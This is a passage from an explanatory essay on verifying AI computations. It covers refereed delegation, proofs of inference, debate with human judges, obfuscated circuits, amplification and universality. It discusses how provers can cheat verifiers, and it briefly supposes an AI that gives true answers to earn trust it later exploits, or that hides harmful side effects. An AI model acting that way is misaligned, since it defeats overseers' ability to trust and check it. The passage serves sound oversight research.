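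A trace covers only one input, so someone may still want reasons that cover every input. A proof can provide them without listing the cases, as the two-line proof for the parity chain does. A complete list of cases would also cover every input, but the theorems show that it can be exponentially long.

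## The view that size is no obstacle: every step can be listed and checked cheaply

If somebody can run a network, a computer can store its trace, even if no person could read it. Computer scientists have several ways to check a trace while reading almost none of it, so one can argue that size is no obstacle to checkable reasons.

### Fourteen billion entries for one token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it multiplies nearly all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by intermediate values and adds the products to running sums. That makes about two operations per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards, performs roughly 14 billion operations per token. A person checking one operation per second without stopping would need about 440 years for one token and some 130,000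 years for a reply of 300 tokens. Still, the list of operations grows slowly by the standards of complexity theory, since doubling the parameters only about doubles its length.

Checking a random sample of entries is not enough, because one false entry can change the result even if every later step is correct. In the parity chain, it flips the output. If a trace of 14 billion entries contains a single false one, a random sample of 1,000 has a one in 14 million chance of including it. To read only a small part of the trace, a checker needs either an opponent who knows where the error is or an encoding of the trace in which a single error shows up almost everywhere.

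### Two parties and a referee

In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same computation to two parties. The client accepts the answer if both parties agree. If they disagree, a referee with very little computing power can use bisection to find where their two traces diverge, halving the disputed stretch in every round.

The 20-bit parity chain is small enough to follow by hand, and its correct trace is 1011 1001 0111 1011 001. Suppose one party gets entry 13 wrong and computes everything after it correctly, so that its trace is 1011 1001 0111 0100 110 and ends in 0 instead of 1. The referee asks both parties for entry 10, and they agree. They disagree about entries 15 and 13, but agree that entry 12 is 1. The referee then computes entry 13 from entry 12 and the fourteenth input bit (0), gets 1, and knows which party was wrong. For 14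 billion operations, the same search takes about 34 rounds, because 2^34 is about 17 billion, and the referee still has to compute only one step.

The intermediate state of a large computation can fill many gigabytes, so the parties exchange hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and nobody can feasibly find two sets of data with the same hash. To build a Merkle tree, a party hashes the entries of its trace in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash, the root, remains. Sending the root commits the party to its whole trace. The party can later reveal one entry out of 14 billion, together with about 34 hashes that prove it belongs to that root.

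*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts refereed delegation to running and training neural networks. For training, the referee looks for the first training step at which the parties diverge, and then for the first operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee reruns that operator only if the parties agree on its inputs and differ on its output. Rerunning it takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right result if at least one party is honest. If all of them cheat, the referee exposes all but one and accepts a wrong result.

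This guarantee requires two honest parties to get exactly the same numbers, which graphics processors do not ensure. Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after every addition. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors add long sums in different orders, and the same processor may change the order between runs. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that keeps the order the same. It made a Llama model with about a billion parameters 58 per cent slower on one type of processor and 218 per cent slower on an older type.

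*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) accepts small deviations instead. A dispute narrows to a single operator whose output differs by more than rounding could explain. Recording what a dispute would need adds 0.3 per cent to the running time of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. As with the tent map, small tolerated errors can grow into a large one. Yao and colleagues tested for this with attacks that alter the intermediate values as harmfully as the tolerances allow. No attack succeeded when the tolerances were based on measured differences between processors, but up to 2.4 per cent succeeded on Qwen3-8B when the tolerances were worst-case mathematical bounds, which are 100 to 1,000 times looser. The tighter tolerances seem safe for the models and attacks in the study, but applying them in a dispute requires a committee with an honest majority, which is a stronger assumption than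 one honest party.

In all these schemes, an accepted result certifies only the execution claim (in TAO, up to the tolerance).

### One prover and random challenges

An interactive proof replaces the opponent with random questions from the checker, called the verifier. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a prover convince a verifier of the sum of a very long list of numbers. Suppose the list is 3, 5, 2, 7, whose sum is 17, and the prover claims 18. The verifier asks for the sums of the two halves. These are 8 and 9, so the prover has to misstate at least one, perhaps by answering 9 and 9. The verifier then picks a random number r, multiplies the first half by 1 − r and the second by r, and adds them entry by entry. The result is a list of two numbers, 3(1 − r) + 2r and 5(1 − r) + 7r, whose sum is 8 + r. The prover's answers imply that the sum is 9, which is true only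 if r is 1.

If r comes from a range of two billion values, a prover who makes a false claim in one round will almost certainly enter the next with another false claim, about a list half as long. A list of a trillion numbers takes 40 rounds to reduce to a single number, which combines all the original ones, and the verifier checks that number against the data. If the prover lied about the sum, the claim checked at the end is almost certainly false too, so the verifier doesn't have to guess where to look.

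Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum extended this idea to whole circuits. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) state in *How to Avoid Debate* that the verifier's work grows in proportion to the length of the input and the depth of the circuit, but only as a power of the logarithm of the circuit's size. Removing layers from a circuit can make it exponentially larger, whereas under this protocol each extra layer adds only a modest amount of checking. The theorem requires the circuit to have a short, regular description. A neural network's layout has such a description, but its billions of learned parameters do not. Practical systems therefore treat the parameters as data that the prover commits to in advance, so the verifier never has to read them.

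### Cryptographic proofs of inference

The prover can also generate the random challenges by hashing its own earlier messages. It cannot predict these challenges well enough to prepare a lie that fits them, and the exchange becomes a single file that anyone can check later. In early 2025, Arun and colleagues estimated that producing such a proof took at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself. By November 2026, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reported a factor of 41 to 50, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported 70 to 95 for a system from the AI company Anthropic.

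The table compares both systems with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured on a Llama model.

| System | Model | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 s for one inference | 183 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB |
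| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16.15 billion | About 220 s for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | 18.8 MB per request |

Proving without a graphics processor is much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) ran the system DeepProve on 32 processor threads, and a 16-token text took 104 seconds with the smallest version of GPT-2 and 526 seconds with a larger one. Checking a proof takes far less computation than producing it. Checking takes 2.36 seconds for zkLLM and 19 seconds on one processor core for Sable.

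For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable's trace contains about 600 billion values. At two operations per parameter, the model performs about 10^15 operations on such a text, so the trace has far fewer entries than a complete unrolling. Sumcheck can verify a matrix multiplication from its inputs and outputs, without a record of every product and partial sum.

These proofs concern whole numbers, and floating-point inference does not always return the same result for the same input. Solberg therefore replaces the network with a version that uses only integers, in which every rounding step has exactly one correct result. The integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard test text. For two newer Qwen models, the integer versions score within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school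 mathematics. Solberg points out that the proof covers only the integer network.

Proof systems also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the goal as letting a provider commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it, so that nobody can secretly substitute another. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one most likely to follow a given text, and a reply that the provider cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Sable covers every token of the reply, the rule for stopping and the random choices among likely tokens. But FlashProve hides the model's parameters, while Sable's proofs would gradually leak those of a secret model.

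Schemes can be much faster if the client accepts a weaker guarantee. The one in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* commits to a whole trace in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only the values along sampled paths through the network. But a few paths leave most of the trace unchecked, so cheating that alters only a handful of values would usually go undetected.

Even a perfect proof of this kind supports only the execution claim. If a language model gives the wrong date for a battle, the proof attached to its answer is still valid.

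### When the steps are human judgements

Checking the steps of a computation certifies only that they were carried out correctly, unless the steps themselves bear on whether the answer is right. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers computations in which some steps are questions for a person. Its example is a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan includes searching for studies, judging which have clear methodological flaws and leaving those out, and running a statistical analysis on the rest.

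They model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that any computation can ask a yes-or-no question in a single step. Sumcheck cannot handle such a box in general, because it relies on the algebra of the gates, and nobody can write out a person's judgement as a formula. Some of the best-known theorems about interactive proofs are in fact false for computations with access to an arbitrary oracle. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get around this by bringing back the opponent. Two AI systems debate whether the computation ends in "yes":

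1. System A, which argues for "yes", writes out a transcript of the whole computation, including the answers it expects people to give.
2. System B names one step that A allegedly got wrong and points to the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks the step, putting at most one question to a person. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

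If the true answer is "yes", A can write the true transcript, and B has no false step to name. If the true answer is "no", any transcript that ends in "yes" contains a false step, and B can find one by running the computation itself. The theorem covers any computation that takes T steps and asks the oracle questions of length at most l. The honest system needs time on the order of T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited time, while the judge needs time on the order of l log T and a constant number of questions to the oracle. The log T factor in the judge's time comes from the length of a step's address, which is 34 bits for 14 billion steps.

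In this protocol, the judge must be able to read selected parts of a transcript. In another version, the systems find the false step by bisection, as in refereed delegation, and the judge's work also grows with the amount of memory the computation uses. The one-step check also works when A must find a solution itself. A then writes down the solution with a justification, and the transcript records the checking of both.

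Both systems have to predict what people would say, because they answer the oracle questions in the transcript themselves. Real people answer only the judge's question, so the amount of human work stays the same however long the transcript grows.

When a language model carries out plain-language instructions in such a debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues take the transcript to be the text the model writes, not the trace of its neural network. The transcript leaves out the 14 billion operations behind each token, and nobody needs to check them, because whether a step in the text is acceptable does not depend on how the model produced it. An accepted result certifies that following the plan, with people's answers at each point of judgement, leads to this conclusion. It is as informative about caffeine as the plan and those judgements are. If people tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, that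 mistake will carry over into the debate, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to deal with an oracle that answers some questions wrongly.

### Judges who disagree

People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a second theorem for an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability. At each step, A gives the probability that the next bit of the transcript is 1. The two systems draw the bit together, each contributing a random number so that neither can rig the draw. B can stop the debate at any step to dispute A's probability. In the caffeine review, A might estimate that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If B objects, the judge puts the question to many raters and compares their answers with A's estimate.

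The cost depends on a number K, which measures how sensitive the result is to the oracle. If the probabilities of the oracle's answers shift by at most some small amount, the probability of the final result may shift by at most K times that amount. The number of questions to people grows like K^2, so the method saves effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. With the constants in the published protocol, even K = 1 requires about 20 million answers from raters, though the number does not grow with the length of the transcript. (The Lean version of the theorem uses somewhat different constants.)

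K can be large for tasks that matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if raters approve all T clauses. If each clause's chance of approval drops from 1 to 1 − 1/T, the chance that all pass drops from 1 to about 0.37. K is then roughly as large as T, and the theorem offers no saving over asking about every clause.

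### Doing without the second debater

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic. Debate needs two systems of equal ability, both with the right incentives, and one of them has to tell the truth. Chen and colleagues look instead for proofs with a single prover that still allow questions to an oracle. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed in 2025 that such proofs cannot exist for every computation. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's many unpredictable answers, the verifier has to check them all.

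One solution is to require the computation to be robust, meaning its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. The prover commits to all the questions and answers with a Merkle tree and gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, with those answers, ends in "yes". The verifier then opens 2/ε entries at random and asks the oracle those questions. If more than a fraction ε of the answers are false, the chance the sample misses all of them is at most 1/e^2, or about 14 per cent, and repeating the procedure lowers it further. For ε = 1 per cent, the verifier asks 200 questions, whether the computation asked ten thousand or ten billion.

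Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgement, since people make mistakes and a result that depends on a few of their answers means little. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority. That helps against scattered mistakes, but the definition of robustness also covers mistakes concentrated in one place. If 11 people are asked about each clause of a 1,000-clause contract, six wrong answers out of 11,000 are enough to pass a bad clause. So ε can be at most 5/11,000, and the verifier has to ask 4,400 questions, compared with 1,000 for asking one person about every clause.

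The other approach doesn't require robustness and asks the oracle only one question, but the oracle has to be a polynomial of low degree. The prover encodes all its questions in one polynomial and all the answers in another, and the verifier compares them at a random point. Any database can be extended to such a polynomial, but there is no obvious way to do this for a human rater, because the random point will usually not correspond to a meaningful question.

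### Computations without a transcript for people

All the results with a human oracle start from a computation that people could have checked themselves given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may not always hold, because very powerful AI systems might perform computations that take only polynomial time but "do not have any polynomial length human-verifiable transcript". Chen and colleagues' verifier has a description of the computation but is too weak to run it, and they leave open the related problem of how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do.

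*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a less technical account of the debate results, gives a partial reply. Human judgement is a computation, and under the extended Church–Turing thesis, a widely held assumption, one reasonable kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. So any computation should have a version whose steps people can judge, and that version should be at most polynomially longer. The account acknowledges that this version may still be too long to write down, and that attempts to explore it by recursive debate run into obfuscated arguments.

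The reply works best if "steps that people can judge" includes arithmetic. A person can check any single multiplication in the chess network, so the raw trace meets the condition with no slowdown. But a debate over that trace would establish only that the network outputs +0.8. A debate can establish that White stands better only if people can judge the steps in its transcript as claims about chess, and simulating one computer on another does not provide such steps.

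## The view that the steps mean nothing to the person checking them

In 1948 Alan Turing wrote about a chess program for a "paper machine", a person who carries out written instructions by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that this person need not know how to play chess, or even that the symbols on the paper are chess moves. An inspector could confirm that the person followed every instruction without knowing whether the move was good. Some people think a learned judgement can't be turned into checkable reasons because the steps mean nothing to the person checking them, rather than because the record is too long.

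### One man in a room, 1,400 students in a stadium

The best-known form of this idea comes from the philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to the symbols that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the incoming symbols are stories and questions about them, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose one story is about a man who storms out of a restaurant without paying because his hamburger arrives burnt. When asked in Chinese whether the man ate the hamburger, Searle hands out the symbols for "no" without knowing that the story mentions a hamburger.

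Searle was attacking the claim that a computer running the right program literally understands. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and that he would then be the whole system and still not understand a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections to this answer. Jack Copeland, for example, argues that something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not, just as parts of our brains solve the equations that let us catch a ball.

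Both sides agree that the man in the room does not understand Chinese, so for checking it does not matter who is right about the system. Suppose a misprint in the rules makes the room wrongly answer that the man in the story ate the hamburger. Searle would follow the misprinted rule, an inspector who knows no Chinese would approve, and neither could notice the mistake. The inspection supports only the execution claim, that Searle followed the rules as written.

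Adding more people would not help by itself. In a 1961 story by Anatoly Dneprov, 1,400 mathematics students spend four hours in a stadium doing small calculations on binary numbers and passing the results to one another. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

### Two circuits, one trace

The same thing can happen in a circuit of nine gates. An XOR gate gives the same result as three gates that compute (x AND y) XOR (x OR y), because AND and OR differ exactly when x and y differ. The table shows two circuits for the parity of four bits a, b, c and d, each with three ANDs, three ORs and three XORs, and gives their values for the input 1011.

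| Gate | Plain circuit | Value | Scrambled circuit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | a AND b | 0 | a AND b | 0 |
| g2 | a OR b | 1 | c OR d | 1 |
| g3 | g1 XOR g2 | 1 | g1 XOR g2 | 1 |
| g4 | g3 AND c | 1 | a OR b | 1 |
| g5 | g3 OR c | 1 | c AND d | 1 |
| g6 | g4 XOR g5 | 0 | g4 XOR g5 | 0 |
| g7 | g6 AND d | 0 | g3 AND g6 | 0 |
| g8 | g6 OR d | 1 | g3 OR g6 | 1 |
| g9 | g7 XOR g8 | 1 | g7 XOR g8 | 1 |

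In the plain circuit, g3, g6 and g9 hold the parity of the first two, three and four bits. In the scrambled circuit, g3 is 1 when exactly one of two statements is true: that a and b are both 1, and that at least one of c and d is 1. A person counting 1s would have no reason to want that value. Yet the circuits give the same output on all 16 inputs, and on this input their traces are identical. Each trace passes every local check against its own circuit. The 0 at g6 means that the first three bits contain an even number of 1s only in the plain circuit, so a reader cannot work out what the entries mean from the trace alone.

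Two rewriting steps lead from the plain circuit to the scrambled one. The first adds the bits as (a + b) + (c + d) instead of one after another. The second changes the pairing, so that "a AND b" is paired with "c OR d" and "a OR b" with "c AND d". Each step replaces a few gates with the same number of gates that compute the same result.

A patient reader can undo this in a few minutes. In *Towards General-Purpose Program Obfuscation via Local Mixing*, Canetti, Chamon and colleagues propose making a very large number of such changes at random. Each change is easy to undo alone, but they hope that together the changes completely hide the original program's structure. The method succeeds if no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that have the same length and compute the same function. In that case, nobody could tell in practice whether a scrambled circuit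 started out as a running parity or as something unreadable.

Scrambling a circuit without changing its function requires spare gates. A 19-gate circuit for the parity of 20 bits can use each bit and each intermediate value only once, and an AND or OR anywhere in it would sometimes hide a flipped bit from the output. Every gate must therefore be an XOR or its negation, and its output is the parity of some group of bits or the opposite of that parity. Larger circuits can vary much more. Chamon, Ruckenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Circuit complexity and functionality*, count circuits made of reversible gates, which never turn two different states of the wires into the same state. For 20 wires, one of their gate sets has 3,820 gates, each of which undoes itself when applied twice. Adding 50 such cancelling pairs to a 19-gate parity circuit gives more than 10^179 circuits of 119 gates with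 the same function. These are still easy to read because the two gates of each pair are side by side, but further rewriting can separate them.

No one has proven that local rewriting hides everything. Canetti and colleagues argue only informally that it does so for random circuits, and they need a new assumption to extend the method to all circuits. *Verifiable Quantum Advantage and Computation via Quantum Circuit Obfuscation* (2026) builds on the approach and leaves the design of secure rewriting rules to future work. Other methods of scrambling programs have firmer security proofs, but Canetti and colleagues consider them far too slow for practical use. Some circuits are therefore probably unreadable in this strong sense. But nobody trains neural networks to hide how they work, so the example shows only that such unreadability is possible.

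Whoever scrambled a circuit can prove it correct by handing over the list of rewrites. A checker can confirm each rewrite locally, which shows that the scrambled circuit does the same thing as the plain one, and the two-line proof about running parities shows that the plain one is correct. Without the list, nobody knows an efficient general method for checking that the two circuits are equivalent. Jordan (2013), in *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete*, shows that deciding whether two reversible circuits do the same thing is as hard as any problem in co-NP. Chamon and colleagues argue that, unless NP equals co-NP, some pairs of equivalent circuits have no short list of rewrites between them, because a short list for every pair would give every equivalence a short proof.

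### Good judgement with nothing to act on

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, used the Chinese room to criticise amplification, Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI systems that do what people want. The proposal starts with an agent that can work on a problem only briefly. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes ways to combine short runs so that they achieve more than one run could. The agent can work on the problem repeatedly and leave notes for its successor, or it can pass parts of the problem to copies of itself, which can do the same. With no limit on the number of copies, this arrangement is called HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In amplification, developers train an AI system to imitate such a group, build a new group from copies of that system, and repeat the process.

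Yudkowsky recalled Christiano describing people who live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of them with any idea of the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" and argued that people can apply good judgement only to what they understand. The man in Searle's room can't express his own taste in restaurant orders, and decent people who each compute one step of a plan can't steer the plan away from harm. Letting them write a different symbol from the one the rules call for wouldn't help, because they don't know what either symbol will lead to.

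Yudkowsky's example was Hessian-free optimization, a method for training neural networks. It uses information about how the slope of the error changes as the parameters change, without writing out the full table of second derivatives (the Hessian), which would have a trillion entries for a network with a million parameters. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic in the morning, can understand algebra by the evening, and then stop working for good. He asked how any number of them could invent this method, except by acting as parts of a machine running an AI that none of them understands. People can think of a single second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no everyday comparison that would let someone without calculus use Hessian-free optimization in a design.

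Christiano replied that he did not claim a system is aligned (does what people want) just because its parts are. In his view, systems go wrong because of specific optimization pressures inside them. He wanted to start with weak agents free of these pressures, combine them in ways that make them more capable without introducing such pressures, and repeat. He agreed that aligned agents could together carry out a harmful optimization, and that the scheme would then have made no progress on the original problem. He thought he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how far people can break thinking down into small pieces, and he wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment.

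Yudkowsky's example shows that correct steps and good intentions are not enough to produce a judgement about the whole, but not that every way of dividing the work has this defect. The example depends largely on the one-day limit, and he granted that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos would have less of a problem, since they could learn calculus. It is harder to say whether there are ideas that a person with only a day cannot understand, however well others summarise them.

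### What it takes to know what a computation knows

In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano (2019) tries to define what an overseer, A, would have to know about a computation, C. The overseer, which might be a debate or an HCH, answers questions in ordinary language, so people can find out what it believes by asking. The computation can be anything, including a neural network that does not answer questions.

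Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. We might show a chess program a position, assume it is trying to win, and infer from its move that it expects Black to win a certain line. Or we might look at how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, we can say it "knows" the number is prime. The method of ascribing beliefs must not do the difficult computation itself, though Christiano does not define exactly what that rules out.

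A cannot be more accurate than C on every question, because even a bad program sometimes guesses right. Christiano therefore compares them from the point of view of a third party. Let E be this person's expectations, E_A those of the overseer, and E_C those ascribed to the computation. A dominates C if the following holds for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact F about E_A and E_C:

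E[X given F] = E[E_A[X] given F]

Suppose the third party learns that A gives White a 55 per cent chance of winning and that the beliefs ascribed to C imply 80 per cent. If A dominates C, the third party should still expect about 55 per cent, because A's estimate already reflects everything useful in C's. A family of overseers is "ascription universal" if, for every computation, it includes an overseer that dominates all the beliefs one can reasonably ascribe to that computation. Christiano wants this overseer to be only slightly more powerful than the computation.

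An overseer can check every entry in a trace and still miss much of the information in the computation. Christiano's example is a computation that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. Its trace lists the states of atoms, and anyone who knows the physics can check each entry. The trace may determine whether Bob is about to stand up, but no entry mentions Bob. To learn what Bob is about to do, the overseer needs a bridging hypothesis that connects the low-level quantities with facts people have words for. One such hypothesis is that a certain cluster of atoms is Bob.

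Overseers can test a bridging hypothesis much as scientists test other hypotheses. It gains support if it explains further facts about Alice and Bob, or if the simulation is consistent with what we already know about people, such as that nobody is in two places at once. The bridging hypothesis "g6 holds the parity of the first three bits" is correct for the plain parity circuit but false for the scrambled one. The error doesn't show in the trace for 1011, but it does for the input 1100, where g6 is 1 and the parity of the first three bits, 110, is 0.

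Christiano hopes that finding the right bridging hypothesis is not much harder than finding the simulation, since a simulation that explains many facts about people must already encode part of the connection. The scrambled circuit is a reason for caution, because its output can be correct even if its intermediate values don't correspond to anything a person would name.

### Trusting a method for its record

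Christiano's example of "alien reasoning" is a program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise today. It searches the square tables of numbers that satisfy a long list of constraints and picks the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. Then it outputs the entry in that table's top left corner.

The program makes sense once we know what its rows and columns represent. Row i and column i represent the same statement about the world, and statement 1 is "the market will rise today". The entry in row i and column j is the probability that statements i and j are both true. If statements 1 and 2 together imply statement 3, then 1 and 3 must be true together at least as often as 1 and 2, so the entry in row 1 and column 3 must be at least as large as the entry in row 1 and column 2. Choosing the largest determinant roughly amounts to assuming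 no connections beyond those the constraints require. If one row represents something certain, two statements that each have probability 1/2 and no known connection get a joint probability of 1/4, like two fair coins both landing heads.

Someone who checks the arithmetic doesn't see why the matrix program works. Christiano doesn't expect an overseer to rely on the argument for why it works, because finding that argument may be much harder than finding the program, and a version people could follow may be much longer. He also doubts that every good way of reasoning has a clean argument behind it. The matrix program has one, but he uses it as a stand-in for methods that have none. To use such a method's output, an overseer has to infer from the method's past success that it works.

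The record consists of past forecasts, so it directly supports only the top left entry. To learn from the other entries, the overseer still has to work out what the rows stand for. Christiano suggests that a good reasoner would look for one explanation that covers both the constraints and the successful forecasts. One candidate is that the world, under the intended reading, tends to match tables with large determinants. If this is simpler than explaining the constraints and the forecasts separately, the reasoner has grounds to believe it and to trust the rest of the table. Christiano calls this discussion "pretty speculative" and says he has no formal theory of reasoning that covers the case.

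Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) presents a more hopeful conjecture about explanations. It concerns reversible circuits with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, some of which have the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and if the outputs were random, about a thousand of them would end in ten zeros too. If none does, that calls for an explanation. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has an explanation of polynomial length that a fast verifier accepts, and that for 99 per cent of random circuits the verifier accepts no explanation. But the explanations only have to satisfy a program, so even a proof of the conjecture would not guarantee that people can understand them.

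### Steps that people cannot open either

Human experts also reach conclusions by steps they cannot explain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has used the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as an example of thinking that seems impossible to break down. *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (Zhu, 2019) quotes the full story of how Ramanujan solved a friend's puzzle. The puzzle describes a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500, and the numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He said he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, "the answer came to my mind".

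The house in the street puzzle is number 204 out of 288, and anyone can check that the house numbers on each side of it add up to 20,706. Zhu accepts that people can verify most of Ramanujan's results by explicit reasoning, but sees no reason to think that such reasoning could reproduce the intuitions behind them. An overseer that is universal in Christiano's sense would have to understand an AI mathematician that thinks like Ramanujan, and checking its theorems might not be enough for that.

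Rafael Harth explains such cases in terms of cognitive primitives, computations the brain performs without conscious access to the steps. Most people have a primitive for 5 × 8 and another for working out where a ball will land. A programmer may have one for 2^10, which other people have to reach by repeated doubling, and a chess professional has many for estimating how promising a position is. In Harth's account, "intuition" is what people call a primitive's result when they cannot justify it afterwards, rather than a separate way of thinking. Harth holds that nearly all the steps in any thinking are hidden in the same way.

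This causes trouble for any scheme that divides a problem among people. A primitive can't be split, so the scheme must rely on primitives the workers already have or help them form new ones. Forming new ones usually takes talent and years of practice, which people who work for one day do not have. Starting with experts helps, but they still lack the primitives of someone like Ramanujan.

Harth's account also shows that checkable reasons cannot require people to understand every step completely, since people don't understand their own thinking that well. When a grandmaster says that White stands better, the grandmaster understands part of that judgement no better than everyone else understands the network's +0.8. People trust the judgement mostly because the grandmaster wins games.

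### When the answer is right anyway

A checker who can't understand the steps needs some other assurance that the answer is right. With that assurance, the steps might not need to mean anything to the checker, just as an opaque step can be good enough when it comes from a grandmaster.

Sometimes the answer is easy to check directly, as with Ramanujan's house 204, so nobody needs to know how it was found. A proof that covers all inputs can also show that the answers are correct. But the proof for the parity chain relies on what the intermediate values mean, so it applies to the scrambled circuit only because a list of rewrites turns that circuit back into the plain one.

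Otherwise, the main source is a record of success, which requires some way of telling successes from failures. Yudkowsky made this point about AlphaGo, a program that became very strong at Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Training can keep correcting such a program because the rules of Go determine who has won. He contrasted it with a network whose moves get better the longer it runs, but only up to a point. If developers keep training new networks to imitate its longer runs, with no outside measure of success, they can't tell when the play stops improving.

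A record can also miss rare failures. A parity circuit that is wrong on one of the 1,048,576 strings of 20 bits has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing 1,000 random tests. A reader can find the faulty gate in the plain circuit by checking each gate against its known function, but in a thoroughly scrambled circuit the reader doesn't know what any gate is for. A record is even weaker evidence about a system that gives true answers to earn trust it plans to exploit later.

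A program that gives a correct answer may also have side effects that the answer doesn't reveal. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves a Rubik's cube and also switches the computer's memory on and off in a pattern that sends mobile phone signals. Running the program shows that it solves the cube, but the signals can't be detected from the solution. Christiano agreed that this kind of problem is hard. He proposed giving a more capable overseer enough insight into a system's internal workings to recognise such side effects, which still requires someone to know what the steps mean.

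## How much longer the reasons become when each step must make sense to a person

A trace lists a network's own steps and is about as long as the computation. Reasons that a person can follow as claims about chess would consist of different steps, and there might be far more of them, though nobody has measured how many. Researchers who work on debate have made two estimates that cannot both be right. One allows such reasons to be exponentially longer than the computation, while the other puts them at polynomially longer at most.

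### Two estimates

The exponential estimate dates from 2020, when Barnes and Christiano described their earlier hopes for debate in *Debate update*. They had imagined that a model's "clever representations" might let it solve problems whose solutions would take exponentially many steps in terms people understand. The debaters would then unpack only the parts in dispute. This was a supposition, without a theorem or a worked example of such a gap. They expected a large gap of some kind because experts can justifiably be 90 per cent confident of many answers that they could not support, in a reasonable time, with an argument a layperson can verify step by step. Experts have concepts that shorten the argument, and they often trust those concepts from experience, without having derived them from simpler ones.

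The polynomial estimate comes from *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, 2024), which argues from the extended Church–Turing thesis that a person could do what the AI system does in at most polynomially more steps.

They concede that this leaves room for a weaker complaint, because a polynomial can be enormous. If n machine steps became n^2 steps that make sense to a person, the 14 billion operations behind a single token would become about 2 × 10^20. The polynomial n^100 exceeds 10^30 even when n is 2.

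### What simulation guarantees

The extended Church–Turing thesis guarantees that the computation can be broken into steps a person could carry out. The network's arithmetic operations are such steps, since a person could do them with pencil and paper. But doing so only reproduces the trace, which a person can check without understanding how it relates to chess.

If a chess expert's brain is a computer, the thesis guarantees that it can run some program that computes the same function as the network, with only a polynomial slowdown. The pencil-and-paper program already meets that guarantee. The thesis does not guarantee a program whose intermediate results are thoughts about weak squares and pawn structure, so it does not imply that the expert could reach the network's verdict by thinking about chess. It also describes only how the slowdown grows as inputs get longer, so it gives no figure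 for a particular network of fixed size.

Simulation also takes the network's parameters as given, so the trace doesn't explain why those parameters lead to true answers. Brown-Cohen and Irving raise the possibility that a model has learned a fast heuristic in training, while the reasoning that a human could judge for the same answer is as long as the whole training set. If the training set has ten trillion tokens, that is only about 700 times the number of operations a model with 7 billion parameters performs for one token, so the increase is not exponential. Reading the tokens at one per second would still take more than 300,000 years.

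### Where an exponential could come from

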